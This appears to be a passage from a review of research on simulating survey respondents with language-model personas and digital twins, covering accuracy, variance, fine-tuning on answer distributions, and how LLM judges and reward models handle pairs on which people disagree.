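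Bisbee and colleagues (2024) tested the method on feelings toward social and political groups, rated from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the traits of 7,530 election-study respondents and generated 30 sets of ratings for each. Every average rating was within one standard deviation of the human average, and the order of the groups roughly matched the human order. This is a lenient test, because two populations whose averages differ by a full standard deviation can have very different opinions.

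The personas got both group averages and the spread of ratings wrong. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats did, by 10 to 20 points. The personas' ratings also varied far less than people's, especially for racial and religious groups. The gap between how warmly partisans rated their own side and the other side had a standard deviation of 31.4 among people and 16.1 among personas, so the personas had about a quarter of the human variance. Averaging each persona's 30 responses did not cause this shortfall, because Bisbee and colleagues measured spread using one response per persona.

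These errors would mislead someone planning a survey. The partisan gap had grown by 7.8 points since 2012 in the human data and by 12.5 in the simulated data. The larger effect and smaller variance in the simulated data implied that a survey of 33 partisans would detect the growth with 99% probability. Based on the human data, the survey would need about 300. The simulated relationships between traits and ratings were unreliable too. In regressions predicting the ratings, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between people and personas, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

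Bisbee and colleagues also ran the same prompt in April, June and July of 2023. The June ratings were close to April's. OpenAI updated the model in late June, and in July the coldest ratings were warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler.

Short-term stability has improved since then. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes an experiment by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, who repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They compared three samples of people with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic results came to match their own earlier results closely, but they didn't match people's results as closely. The experiment covered only three weeks, and it doesn't show that answers would stay the same if the model changed.

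Reordering the traits in the prompt can change the results as much as a model update does. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) changed only the order, and some estimates of public opinion moved by ten points or more. They also observe that later researchers have generally cited Bisbee and colleagues' accurate averages as evidence that silicon sampling works.

### Exaggerated and erased differences

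Recent tests show that both kinds of error remain. In a September 2026 Pew Research Center report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five Pew colleagues (2026) found that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In a chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) adds that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and made some answers look nearly universal.

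A model that gave each persona its group's most common answer would exaggerate differences between groups on questions where their majorities disagree and produce near-unanimity where the majorities agree. GPT-6 Sol's simulated Americans answered some Pew questions nearly unanimously, which fits the second pattern.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared the answers three leading models gave when assigned personas with the results of ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values, and the groups differed by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than simply using the survey's average answer for every group.

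The apartment example shows that personas can rank groups correctly and still be less accurate than the average. Giving both groups the citywide figure of 50% is wrong by 15 points for each. The exaggerating personas correctly put renters above owners but are wrong by 30 points for each. If the overall figure is right, personas are more accurate than the average for a group only when they place it on the correct side of the average and at less than twice its true distance. Groups defined by sex or age often differ by just a few points, so even a modest stereotype can exceed that limit.

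This baseline has an advantage because it takes the average from the survey itself, while a model has to estimate both the average and the differences between groups. A model could therefore do worse than the baseline even if it described those differences correctly. But Ratto's other results show that this advantage doesn't fully explain the models' performance. The models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and they sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. They were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

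The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and compressed them on others. Ratto found that, on specific questions, the models erased group differences in access to services and other lived experience but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found a nearly opposite pattern. Models given respondents' demographic records made groups look too alike overall. They preserved differences in circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most strongly for religious and ethnic groups.

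The disagreement may come partly from the questions. A model can infer from a demographic label such as low income that a person is more likely to rent, but it can infer less about whether that person could get a doctor's appointment. Giving every member of a group the group's most common answer would also exaggerate differences between groups whose most common answers differ, and erase differences between groups that share the same one. It would not explain reversed differences, which require a mistake about which group holds a view more often.

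Party labels seem to produce exaggeration more consistently. Shor and colleagues had 18 models predict how respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study answered 30 policy questions. The models relied heavily on party on every issue and used other traits much less accurately. They did better than random guessing, and larger models generally did better than small ones, but accuracy fell substantially for uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans. A model that relies on one label has little basis for a prediction when a person's other traits suggest a different answer.

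Shor and colleagues chose 2021 because they were reasonably sure that every model's training data covered that year. The models may therefore have seen published results from the survey, which makes their errors more notable. The finding about rare groups weakens a common argument for silicon sampling, that it could replace interviews with people whom pollsters struggle to reach. Researchers have the fewest human answers from those people to check the personas against.

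In cross-national surveys, country can influence simulated answers the way party does in American ones. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared answers from two open-weight models with European Social Survey responses to 42 questions in 30 countries. It found that the simulated answers reflected assumptions about each country more than the attitudes of the individuals described. Such a sample could rank countries sensibly but be of little use for studying disagreement within them.

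### Accurate totals on familiar questions

Synthetic samples can closely match the overall population on familiar questions and still be far off for subgroups. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) summarizes earlier tests by the polling firm Verasight. On frequently asked political questions, the firm's synthetic samples came within four percentage points of the population figures, but the error averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest.

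Part of the subgroup error must be noise in the human sample. With 50 people in a subgroup, an evenly split answer has a standard error of about seven points. Noise can't easily account for an average error of 10 points or for errors that all lean the same way, but it makes the 30-point figure less striking. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding that synthetic samples fail.

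Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the model predicted approval for about 20% of the people who disapproved of Donald Trump. If 55% of the public disapproves, that error moves 11% of the sample to the approving side. The approval rating can stay within four points of the true figure only if at least 7% of the sample moves the other way. An accurate rating would then be weak evidence that the personas resembled the people they were based on.

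The overall result was also wrong when Verasight asked a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes. The personas put the wrong position ahead, overstated support for both positions and almost never answered "don't know." Polls on presidential approval are published constantly, and approval's strong link to party is well known, so a model can do well on that question through recall, party stereotypes or both. Neither helps much with zoning, which divides people within each party and on which many have no settled view.

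When personas leave out "don't know" answers, they also lose some of the spread of human opinion. Suppose 45% of people support a change, 35% oppose it and 20% aren't sure. Personas that split 56/44 between support and opposition preserve the ratio of the two sides, but their distribution is 0.20 from the human one in total variation. A reader of the simulated result would also conclude that the whole public had made up its mind.

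### Too little variance and too much consistency

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) measured spread directly. Its simulated respondents' answers varied less than people's on all 27 World Values Survey questions, which covered ethical norms and immigration. Their variance was about 24% of the human variance, so their standard deviation was about half as large. The 2024 study of GPT-3.5 found a similar ratio for partisan feelings, but the questions and measures differ too much for the two figures to show a trend.

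Personas can also be too consistent from one question to the next. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, on 52 attitude questions. A single underlying dimension explained substantially more of the variation in the personas' answers than in people's answers.

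A persona's view on one issue predicts its other views better than a real person's does. Many real respondents support abortion rights and oppose gun control, or want lower taxes and more spending on health care, but a silicon sample has too few respondents like these. The shortage may not show up in the totals for any single question, because two exaggerated camps of the right size give the same totals as a mixed public.

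The correlation between opinions matters when a researcher combines answers to different questions. Suppose half of a population supports policy A and half supports policy B, and the two opinions are unrelated. A quarter of the population then supports both. If every simulated persona that supports A also supports B, half of the personas support both, even though the total for each policy is correct. A developer looking for a model behavior that satisfies people who support only one of the policies would find none in the simulated sample.

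### Digital twins and what accuracy rewards

The strongest favorable results come from digital twins built on long interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports work by Park and colleagues, who interviewed people and had a model answer survey questions in their place. The people also answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart. The twin's normalized accuracy is its accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68% of their first answers, the twin scores 0.85.

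On the General Social Survey, twins based on interviews scored 0.83, twins based on both interviews and surveys scored 0.86, and personas with only demographic traits scored 0.74. The twins scored 0.80 on a personality questionnaire and 0.66 on economic games, where people divide or invest money. The lower score on games is similar to the pattern in SimBench, where models predicted stated opinions better than choices between gambles.

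Other researchers obtained similar figures with questionnaires instead of interviews. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), one set of digital twins matched 71.7% of people's answers, about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own answers. Although the twins predicted most individual answers, they reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects tested, which are differences in how people respond to different versions of a situation.

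These scores can be high even when spread is too low, because a model is most accurate when it gives the most likely answer for each person. In the apartment example, 65% of renters say yes. A model with no further information about each renter is right 65% of the time if it says yes for all of them, but its answers then omit the minority view. If it instead says yes for a randomly chosen 65% of them, it reproduces the group's distribution exactly but is right only 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time.

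Twins avoid this trade-off to the extent that they can identify which renters disagree. If a renter reveals in an interview that she dislikes construction noise, and her twin correctly answers "no" as a result, both accuracy and spread improve. The rise from 0.74 to 0.83 suggests that the interviews contained a good deal of such information. The score of 0.74 for demographics alone is harder to interpret, because a model can match most respondents by giving the popular answer on questions where most people agree.

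Shor and colleagues report the proportionate reduction in error, which compares a model with a rule that always predicts the majority answer. If the rule makes E₁ errors and the model makes E₂, the measure is (E₁ − E₂)/E₁. When 90% of people agree, a model with 90% accuracy scores 0. When 60% agree, a model with 70% accuracy scores (40 − 30)/40 = 0.25. A positive score means the model predicts individuals' answers better than the majority rule does, but the score doesn't measure whether the simulated population is as divided as the real one.

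Average error on a scale has a similar weakness, because a model that guesses near the average for everyone makes small errors for most people and large ones at the extremes. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models estimate people's personality scores from their writing, then checked people with unusually low or high scores separately. Many of the estimates stayed close to the average, so a low average error did not show that a model had captured the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

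*Synthetic Personalities* and the studies of missing variance are therefore compatible. A twin with a normalized accuracy of 0.86 can help a researcher fill in one respondent's missing answer, but a thousand such twins may disagree too little with one another to reproduce the distribution of opinion. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) builds personas from panel members' answers from before 2023 and has them predict later answers. It separately scores how well the predictions match each respondent, how well they match the distribution of answers to each question, and how accurate they are across demographic groups.

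### Which details help

Demographic traits predict an individual's opinions poorly. *RealCompanion* (2026) cites a study by Venkit and colleagues in which such traits explained roughly 1.5% of the variance in how similarly two people respond. *RealCompanion* concludes that a persona built from these traits describes very nearly an unrelated person. This is a serious objection to using personas as stand-ins for individuals. It is a weaker objection to using them to estimate the opinions of large groups, because a small average difference between groups can be real and predictable even if it reveals little about any one member.

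The figure also suggests that a persona panel loses most of its spread within demographic groups. If people with the same age, race and income disagree almost as much as people in general, nearly all disagreement is within these groups. Personas that reproduced every average difference between groups would still miss almost all of it if they gave every member of a group the same answer.

Giving the model more information about a person does not always improve its estimates. Verasight found no reliable improvement from doing so. In *Necessary for What?*, real demographic records improved estimates for populations and subgroups only slightly, and for open-weight models most of that gain remained when the researchers used census data or invented personas instead. The records were necessary for comparisons between groups, but the simulated differences depended more on the demographic label than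 on the individual respondent. Bisbee and colleagues had found that a prompt with only political traits did about as well as one that also included demographic traits, but that leaving out the political traits greatly increased errors in estimating feelings about parties and other politically charged groups.

Details probably help when they bear on the question and the model could not have guessed them from the rest of the profile. Party meets both conditions for a question about approval of a president but not for one about zoning. An interview can provide such details on many subjects, which may be why interviews helped Park and colleagues more than extra information helped Verasight.

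*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) deliberately gives personas some views that differ from those of politically similar people. One persona is a white man in his thirties who is a strong Democrat, calls himself liberal and rarely follows politics. The prompt describes his views as somewhat more conservative than those of politically similar people on climate change, noticeably more conservative on taxes and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. Personas who follow politics less get more of these departures.

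This method targets both the missing disagreement within groups and the excessive consistency across issues, because it lets two strong Democrats have different exceptions. But random exceptions could raise the variance to the human level while putting the disagreement on the wrong issues or in the wrong groups, so a test of the method has to check whether the disagreement occurs where it does among real people, as well as the total spread.

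A panel of personas that judges chatbot responses would also need descriptions that help predict those judgments. Age, income and education are unlikely to predict how someone would judge the request for a video game about overthrowing the government, and a general political label may help only slightly. A more useful description would include the person's judgments of other borderline requests, which requires collecting some human preference labels first.

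## Supplying human data by examples, correction or further training

Researchers who have some human answers can put them in the prompt as examples, use them to correct the model's answer distributions, or train the model on them. These methods do little to reduce the need for more human data unless the model also improves on questions, groups or dates that the existing data don't cover.

### Examples in the prompt

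Few-shot steering puts a group's answers to similar questions into the prompt. In the 2024 benchmark from Meister and colleagues, it helped Claude Opus considerably on American political questions but hardly helped GPT-4. Researchers can't always find similar questions. When Liu and colleagues reran that benchmark, they used any five questions from the same country for GlobalOpinionQA, because each country had answered only a small set. Closer matches are easier to find in panels that question the same people many times. *QuEst* (2025) describes predicting a person's view of same-sex marriage from a prompt with that person's answers to the 20 questions closest in meaning.

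A model can learn from examples which way a group leans on a related subject, how divided people usually are, and what a reply should look like. Even unrelated examples provide some of this information. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) drew five examples at random from different groups and questions. They used a Wasserstein-based score on which a perfect match gets 100. When the prompt named no group, the examples raised the average score of written percentages on all three surveys tested, including from 74.6 to 81.1 on the World Values Survey. The examples lowered the score on the other two surveys when the prompt did name the group, from 84.0 to 79.1 and from 83.4 to 80.1, possibly because many of them showed some other group's answers.

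Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, used examples of how the same group had answered similar questions, but found no benefit on OpinionQA. Llama 3 70B's average Wasserstein distance from people's answers was 0.166 with five examples and 0.138 with only the group's name. This is weak evidence against examples, because the measurement method also changed. With examples, the model had to write out percentages in a fixed format, which base models often do badly. Without them, the researchers read its token probabilities.

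Tuned models also seem to make less use of such examples than base models do. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on tasks such as predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On tests of general ability, where examples mainly show what the task is, tuning raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. One explanation the researchers offer is that tuning gives models tendencies too strong for a few examples to override.

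### Correcting distributions afterwards

Kambhatla and colleagues also used human answers to correct models' distributions without changing the models. Their 92 questions came from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. They got distributions from 15 models in three ways: averaging three sets of written percentages, counting five sampled answers, and counting the answers to five paraphrases of the question.

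The correction treats each answer option separately. Suppose a model splits its answers about trust in doctors 60/20/20/0 over four options, and people split 25/50/10/15. This gives four pairs of model and human shares: (0.60, 0.25), (0.20, 0.50), (0.20, 0.10) and (0, 0.15). A regression fitted to many such pairs predicts the human share from the model's share. The researchers apply it to each option of a new question and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

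If the regression is a straight line with slope b, and every question has four options, the corrected share is

b × (model's share) + (1 − b) × ¼.

The correction mixes the model's distribution with a uniform one. With a slope of 0.4, 60/20/20/0 becomes 39/23/23/15, and its total variation distance from the human shares falls from 0.45 to 0.27. The second and third options still get equal shares, although five times as many people chose the second. Kambhatla and colleagues also tried random forests, which can fit curves, but any function that takes one share at a time returns the same value for both options.

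Correction raised the score in 94.8% of combinations of survey, model and method. The table gives averages over the three surveys for the strongest model from each of five families.

| Method | No group named, before | After | Group named, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | 64.0 | 84.6 | 64.0 | 84.7 |
| Paraphrased questions | 64.1 | 84.6 | 66.4 | 84.8 |
| Written percentages | 80.1 | 85.1 | 81.1 | 86.2 |

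Sampled answers gained about 20 points and written percentages only five, so after correction the choice of method hardly mattered.

Some of the corrected distributions were probably uniform. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 pairings of model and method scored exactly 80.3 after correction when the prompt named no group. When Claude, Llama and Mistral wrote out percentages, their corrected scores also matched one another in each of three income groups. Different models are unlikely to match so closely unless the regression made no use of their answers and gave every option the same share. If that happened, the gain from correction shows only how far off the original answers were.

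It would also help explain why the correction needs so little data. The error usually leveled off after one to ten examples, each giving one group's full distribution of answers to one question. So few examples can show that a model's answers are too concentrated, but they can't teach it much about what people think.

Scores rose most for the groups the models had matched worst. When the models wrote percentages and the prompts named no group, the average score rose from 73.3 to 83.9 for South America and from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa, but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand. Much of this comes from one small model, OLMo 2 7B. Without it, South America's gain shrinks from 10.6 points to 3.9. With only four to six test examples per group, few of the differences were statistically significant. Because the prompts named no group and the same regression was used for every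 group, all of them got essentially the same prediction. The correction moved that prediction closer to some groups and further from others.

All these scores are for questions that were not used to fit the regression. When Kambhatla and colleagues fitted it on two surveys and tested it on the third, the corrected distributions still beat the uncorrected ones in 86% to 93% of settings, depending on the survey. The regression may have learned only to flatten concentrated answers, which would help on almost any survey. The researchers did not test the correction at later dates, and they warn that it may need refitting as opinions change.

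### A loss that is lowest at the human split

Training on response distributions changes the model itself. It uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, −Σ p(i) log q(i), but p(i) is the share of people who give answer i rather than a share of text, and q(i) is the probability the model assigns to that answer.

Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" to a question, and the model gives "yes" a probability of q. If researchers train the model on everyone's answers, the average loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.6, where its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero. If they train on the majority answer alone, the loss is −log q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1.

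| Model's split | Loss against the 60/40 shares | Loss against the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60/40 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 70/30 | 0.696 | 0.357 |
| 90/10 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 99/1 | 1.848 | 0.010 |
| 100/0 | infinite | 0 |

Soft and hard labels differ in the same way. The minimum of 0.673 is the entropy of the human answers. Suh and colleagues minimize the KL divergence, which subtracts this constant and so is lowest at the same split.

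They also compared training targets. Llama 2 7B's average Wasserstein distance from people's answers on OpinionQA was 0.106 after training on full distributions and 0.163 after training on majority answers, which is not much better than the 0.178 of a uniform guess. Researchers who have only individual answers can do nearly as well as with full distributions, because 60 copies of "yes" and 40 of "no" give the same average loss as a 60/40 target. With 100 copies per question, the distance was 0.107.

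### New questions and new groups

For this training, Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions with answer distributions for 22 American groups. They trained four base models on 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. They tested them on OpinionQA, which comes from other rounds of the same panel, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The last row of the table shows how far the human distributions would typically move if the researchers resampled the respondents.

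| Model | OpinionQA, prompt only | OpinionQA, trained | General Social Survey, prompt only | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Resampled people | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

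On OpinionQA, training reduced the distance by 32% to 40% compared with the best prompt. (The paper gives the upper figure as 46%, which its table doesn't support.) The gain depended on the subject. Llama 2 7B's distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 on a survey about trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on one about guns. Training also reduced the distance for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, from 0.308, much worse than a uniform guess, to 0.109.

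Training closed an average of 43% of the gap between prompting and the resampling figure for groups left out of the training data, such as age groups, and 47% for the 22 groups in the data. The trained model distinguished between groups rather than predicting the American average for everyone. The distance between its predictions for one level of education and the real answers of another grew as the two levels got further apart, as it does between real groups. The base model's predictions showed no such pattern. Still, people over 65 are also white or Black, Democrats or Republicans, so the training data included their answers under other labels. A population that the surveys had never reached would be a harder test.

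Training can greatly improve a model's predictions and still leave them little better than the human data it learned from. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, tested this on 100 questions from five surveys. They trained models on a small sample of respondents, then compared both the models' predictions and the sample itself with the full survey results. Qwen3-4B's average distance from the full results fell from 0.808 to 0.121 after ordinary training on the human shares, but the sample alone was at 0.135. Llama 3 8B ended up at 0.139, slightly worse than the sample it had trained on.

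Huang and colleagues' method adds a second stage of training. It estimates how answers shift when one trait changes, such as from rural to urban, pools the estimates across many pairs of groups, and uses the result to improve predictions for groups with few respondents. This brought Qwen3-4B to 0.106. They calculate that researchers could reach the same accuracy with 53% to 69% fewer human answers. But pollsters already pool information across groups with ordinary regression, so some of this reduction may be possible without a language model.

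The same method also helped when the models had no human answers to the test questions. On the World Values Survey, it reduced Qwen3-32B's distance by 42% on new questions, 41% for new populations and 32% when both were new.

Sorensen and colleagues' Spectrum Tuning trains a model on individual answers and other samples from more than 90 tasks, including opinion surveys, poems and random numbers. Each training text describes a task and then lists many answers in random order, and only the answers count toward the loss. The model has to predict the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by matching the spread of possible answers. It can also use earlier answers to predict later ones, which trains it to learn from examples.

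The researchers tested three models on seven datasets outside the training data, including GlobalOpinionQA and the book survey. Spectrum Tuning brought the models closer to the target distributions than their base versions in 10 of 21 comparisons, made no significant difference in 10, and did worse in one. The instruction-tuned versions were much further away. On GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma 3 12B's Jensen-Shannon divergence (another measure that is zero for identical distributions) was 0.270 after instruction tuning, 0.094 as a base model and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. Most of the advantage over the instruction-tuned model therefore comes from starting with the base model. These figures cover only the probability on valid answers. Spectrum Tuning has the further practical benefit of reducing the probability on other text, from about half in the base models to less than a tenth.

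One test task was to predict which chatbot reply a particular person preferred. Spectrum Tuning lowered the loss for all three models, for example from 1.62 to 1.43 for Gemma, but Gemma's accuracy rose only from 38.0% to 38.6%. Gemma gave more realistic probabilities without getting much better at picking the person's favorite reply.

### Transfer between topics

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with cross-entropy on 70% of OpinionQA's questions. Its average Wasserstein distance from the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen, almost as low as the 0.12 on the training questions. Over half of this gain may come from simply flattening the model's answer distributions. Raising the temperature by the same amount for every question, which can't change which answers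 the model ranks as more likely, brought the distance down to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing how people answered.

In another experiment, Jo trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Nearly every pairing improved. The gains were largest when the model was trained on COVID-19 or politics and tested on trust in institutions, and when it was trained on artificial intelligence and technology companies and tested on everyday uses of technology such as online dating. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely topics are related. The differences between pairings fit this explanation, but flattening could explain why nearly all of them improved.

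Matching the spread of human answers was harder when the model answered in its own words. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, each answered by 100 respondents. Training the model on a tenth of the 8,714 questions reduced the total variation distance between its answers and the human ones only from about 0.74 to 0.67 on new questions. On about a fifth of the new questions, none of its answers matched a human one, down from 30% before training.

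### Costs to other abilities

A model that learns to spread its answers may also do so where only one answer is right. After training on OpinionQA, Jo's model became less certain and less accurate in almost all of 15 randomly chosen subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its replies to open questions did not noticeably change. Training on *Family Feud* instead raised accuracy on MMLU, but about a third of the model's short stories then broke off early, and its jokes usually stopped before the punchline. Larger models may not have the same problems.

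The models in *Spectrum Tuning* performed about as well as their base models on standard tests of general ability, and generally worse than the instruction-tuned versions. They also often ignored instructions, such as a request to answer in five words. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that being a good chat assistant and matching human distributions conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

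### Later dates

These experiments give almost no evidence about how well models predict opinion at dates later than their training data. Suh and colleagues trained on rounds 61 to 132 of the Pew panel, while 12 of the 14 rounds in OpinionQA came before round 61. They show that a model can predict answers to new questions, mostly from earlier rounds, and leave changes in opinion over time as an open problem. To limit the effects of time, Jo took most of the data for the topic experiment from 2016 to 2019.

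Models without added human data are poor at following changes in opinion. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, each model gave consistent answers when the researchers repeated a survey of computer security staff, but none meaningfully tracked how the staff's answers changed from year to year. Training on old surveys could make this worse by teaching a model the opinions of that period.

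A fair test would train a model on surveys up to a given year and have it predict answers to the same questions in later years. The previous poll should be the baseline, as the human sample was for Huang and colleagues. If support for a policy was 60% in the last survey and is now 52%, a model that still predicts 60% is off by only 8 percentage points, but it does no better than the old poll.

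## How judges label items on which people disagree

A judge's verdict on two chatbot responses, like a survey answer, depends partly on the procedure used to get it, and some procedures produce results that look like human disagreement.

### From two responses to a label

To get a preference label for the earlier question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, a developer puts the question, the 356-word response and the 53-word response into one prompt, labels the responses A and B, and asks the judge which is better. The prompt may allow a tie, or grades such as "slightly better" and "much better." The judge either gives its verdict at once or writes a short explanation first. A program then finds the verdict in the reply and records the winner, so if the judge gave A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.30, the program records only "A".

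The order of the responses also affects the verdict, so developers usually run the comparison again with the order swapped. If the judge picks the long response both times, that response wins. If it picks the first response each time, the pair counts as a tie or as half a vote for each response, which looks the same as an even split among people.

Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer of two responses, and three judges each compare the pair many times in both orders. The table shows how often each judge picks the longer response.

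| Judge | Long response first | Long response second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows position only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Follows position and content | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| Divided in either order | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The second and third judges both match the human share exactly, but the second does so by accident. Two thirds of the variance in its verdicts (0.16 of 0.24) comes from the order of the responses, and it might produce the same 60% for a pair on which everyone agreed. A developer can tell these judges apart only by keeping the results for the two orders separate. The third judge's steady 60/40 split still shows only that the judge is uncertain, not that people are divided.

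### What contradictory verdicts still contain

When a judge compares the same two responses in both orders and its verdicts contradict each other, the probabilities behind them can still show which response it favors. Suppose the judge gives the longer response a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. The verdicts are tied, but the average probability is 0.675, which favors the longer response.

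Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two procedures using Llama 3.1 8B, which explained its reasoning and could declare a tie. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the written verdicts and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before picking a winner. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons in which many pairs have several human judgments, averaging first raised accuracy from 57.5% to 78.1%.

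Those figures come from pairs with a clear winner. For MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues calculated accuracy only on the 1,132 pairs where the human judgments were unanimous, leaving out the other 682. They used all 1,814 pairs to measure the squared error between the judge's output and the average human judgment. Picking a winner after averaging had a higher error (0.222) than leaving contradictory verdicts as ties (0.192). Keeping the judge's output as a fraction did better than either, with an error of 0.144 or 0.155 depending on when the researchers combined the two orders. Storing the fraction is therefore better for a developer who wants to know how people divide, although averaging the probabilities and picking the higher one is better for finding the winner.

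The stored fraction is an imperfect measure even of the judge's own preference. If a judge chooses a response with probability 0.95 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, the simple average is 0.675. If coming first adds a fixed amount to a response's log-odds, removing that effect gives 0.78. Averaging pulls the result toward an even split, and the pull grows with the judge's preference for one position.

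### Ties and divided opinions

Judges that are allowed to declare a tie don't seem to do so for pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, meaning that annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. The judge named a winner on divided MultiPref pairs about as often as on pairs where annotators agreed, but it did so only 42.6% of the time on pairs that most annotators called a tie. It could therefore often detect that two responses were about equally good, but not that people disagreed about them.

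Ties, where annotators find two responses equal, are easy to confuse with divisions, where half strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, because the average preference is near zero in both cases. A standard reward model can't distinguish them because either one can produce a small gap between the two rewards.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response's score. They model an annotator's preference as the difference between two scores, one drawn from each response's distribution. A difference smaller than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 is a strong preference. If the two means are equal and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of annotators call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% do, while 23% strongly prefer one response and another 23%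 strongly prefer the other.

The researchers measured how often each reward model ranked a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label, and two large public models scored 0.40 and 0.49. The models with a variance scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and were as accurate as the standard ones at picking winners. A model that predicted the full distribution of annotators' one-to-five ratings scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These last scores beat guessing but are too low to identify individual divided pairs reliably.

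When both responses refused a request and annotators disagreed about which was better, the judge also favored certain kinds of refusal. In 77% of cases it picked the refusal that encouraged the user to seek professional help, and in 12% the one without such advice. It picked refusals that criticized the user's request or values 65% of the time, but those that plainly stated the chatbot's inability to comply only 22% of the time. Anyone who used this judge to train or rank chatbots would consistently favor one style of refusal where people are divided.

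Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in WildBench, a benchmark in which a judge scores chatbots on real users' requests. They used their rating model to find the 50 most divisive prompts, then read them. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six others, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request and lost five times. A company that trained its chatbot to ask such questions would lose points for a policy that many users prefer.

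This work dates from 2024, so its judges and reward models are old. A newer reward model that gives one number per response would have the same limitation, but a developer can ask a judge directly how people's opinions would split.

### Asking what share of annotators would agree

Ni and colleagues tested how well models answer that question on three kinds of labeling. The models judged whether posts from the Gab Hate Corpus were hate speech, whether texts from GoEmotions expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotion (three separate tasks), and which of two HelpSteer2 chatbot responses people preferred. For each of the five datasets, the researchers made a random set of 1,000 items and a high-variance set of 200. Annotators agreed on many items in the random set, but on each high-variance item, between a third and half of them were in the minority.

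Researchers tested models of five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each prompt included the guidelines from the original annotation project and told the model to consider why annotators might disagree. In one version, the model estimated what share of annotators would apply the label. In the other, it named the most likely label, and the researchers counted its answers over ten runs.

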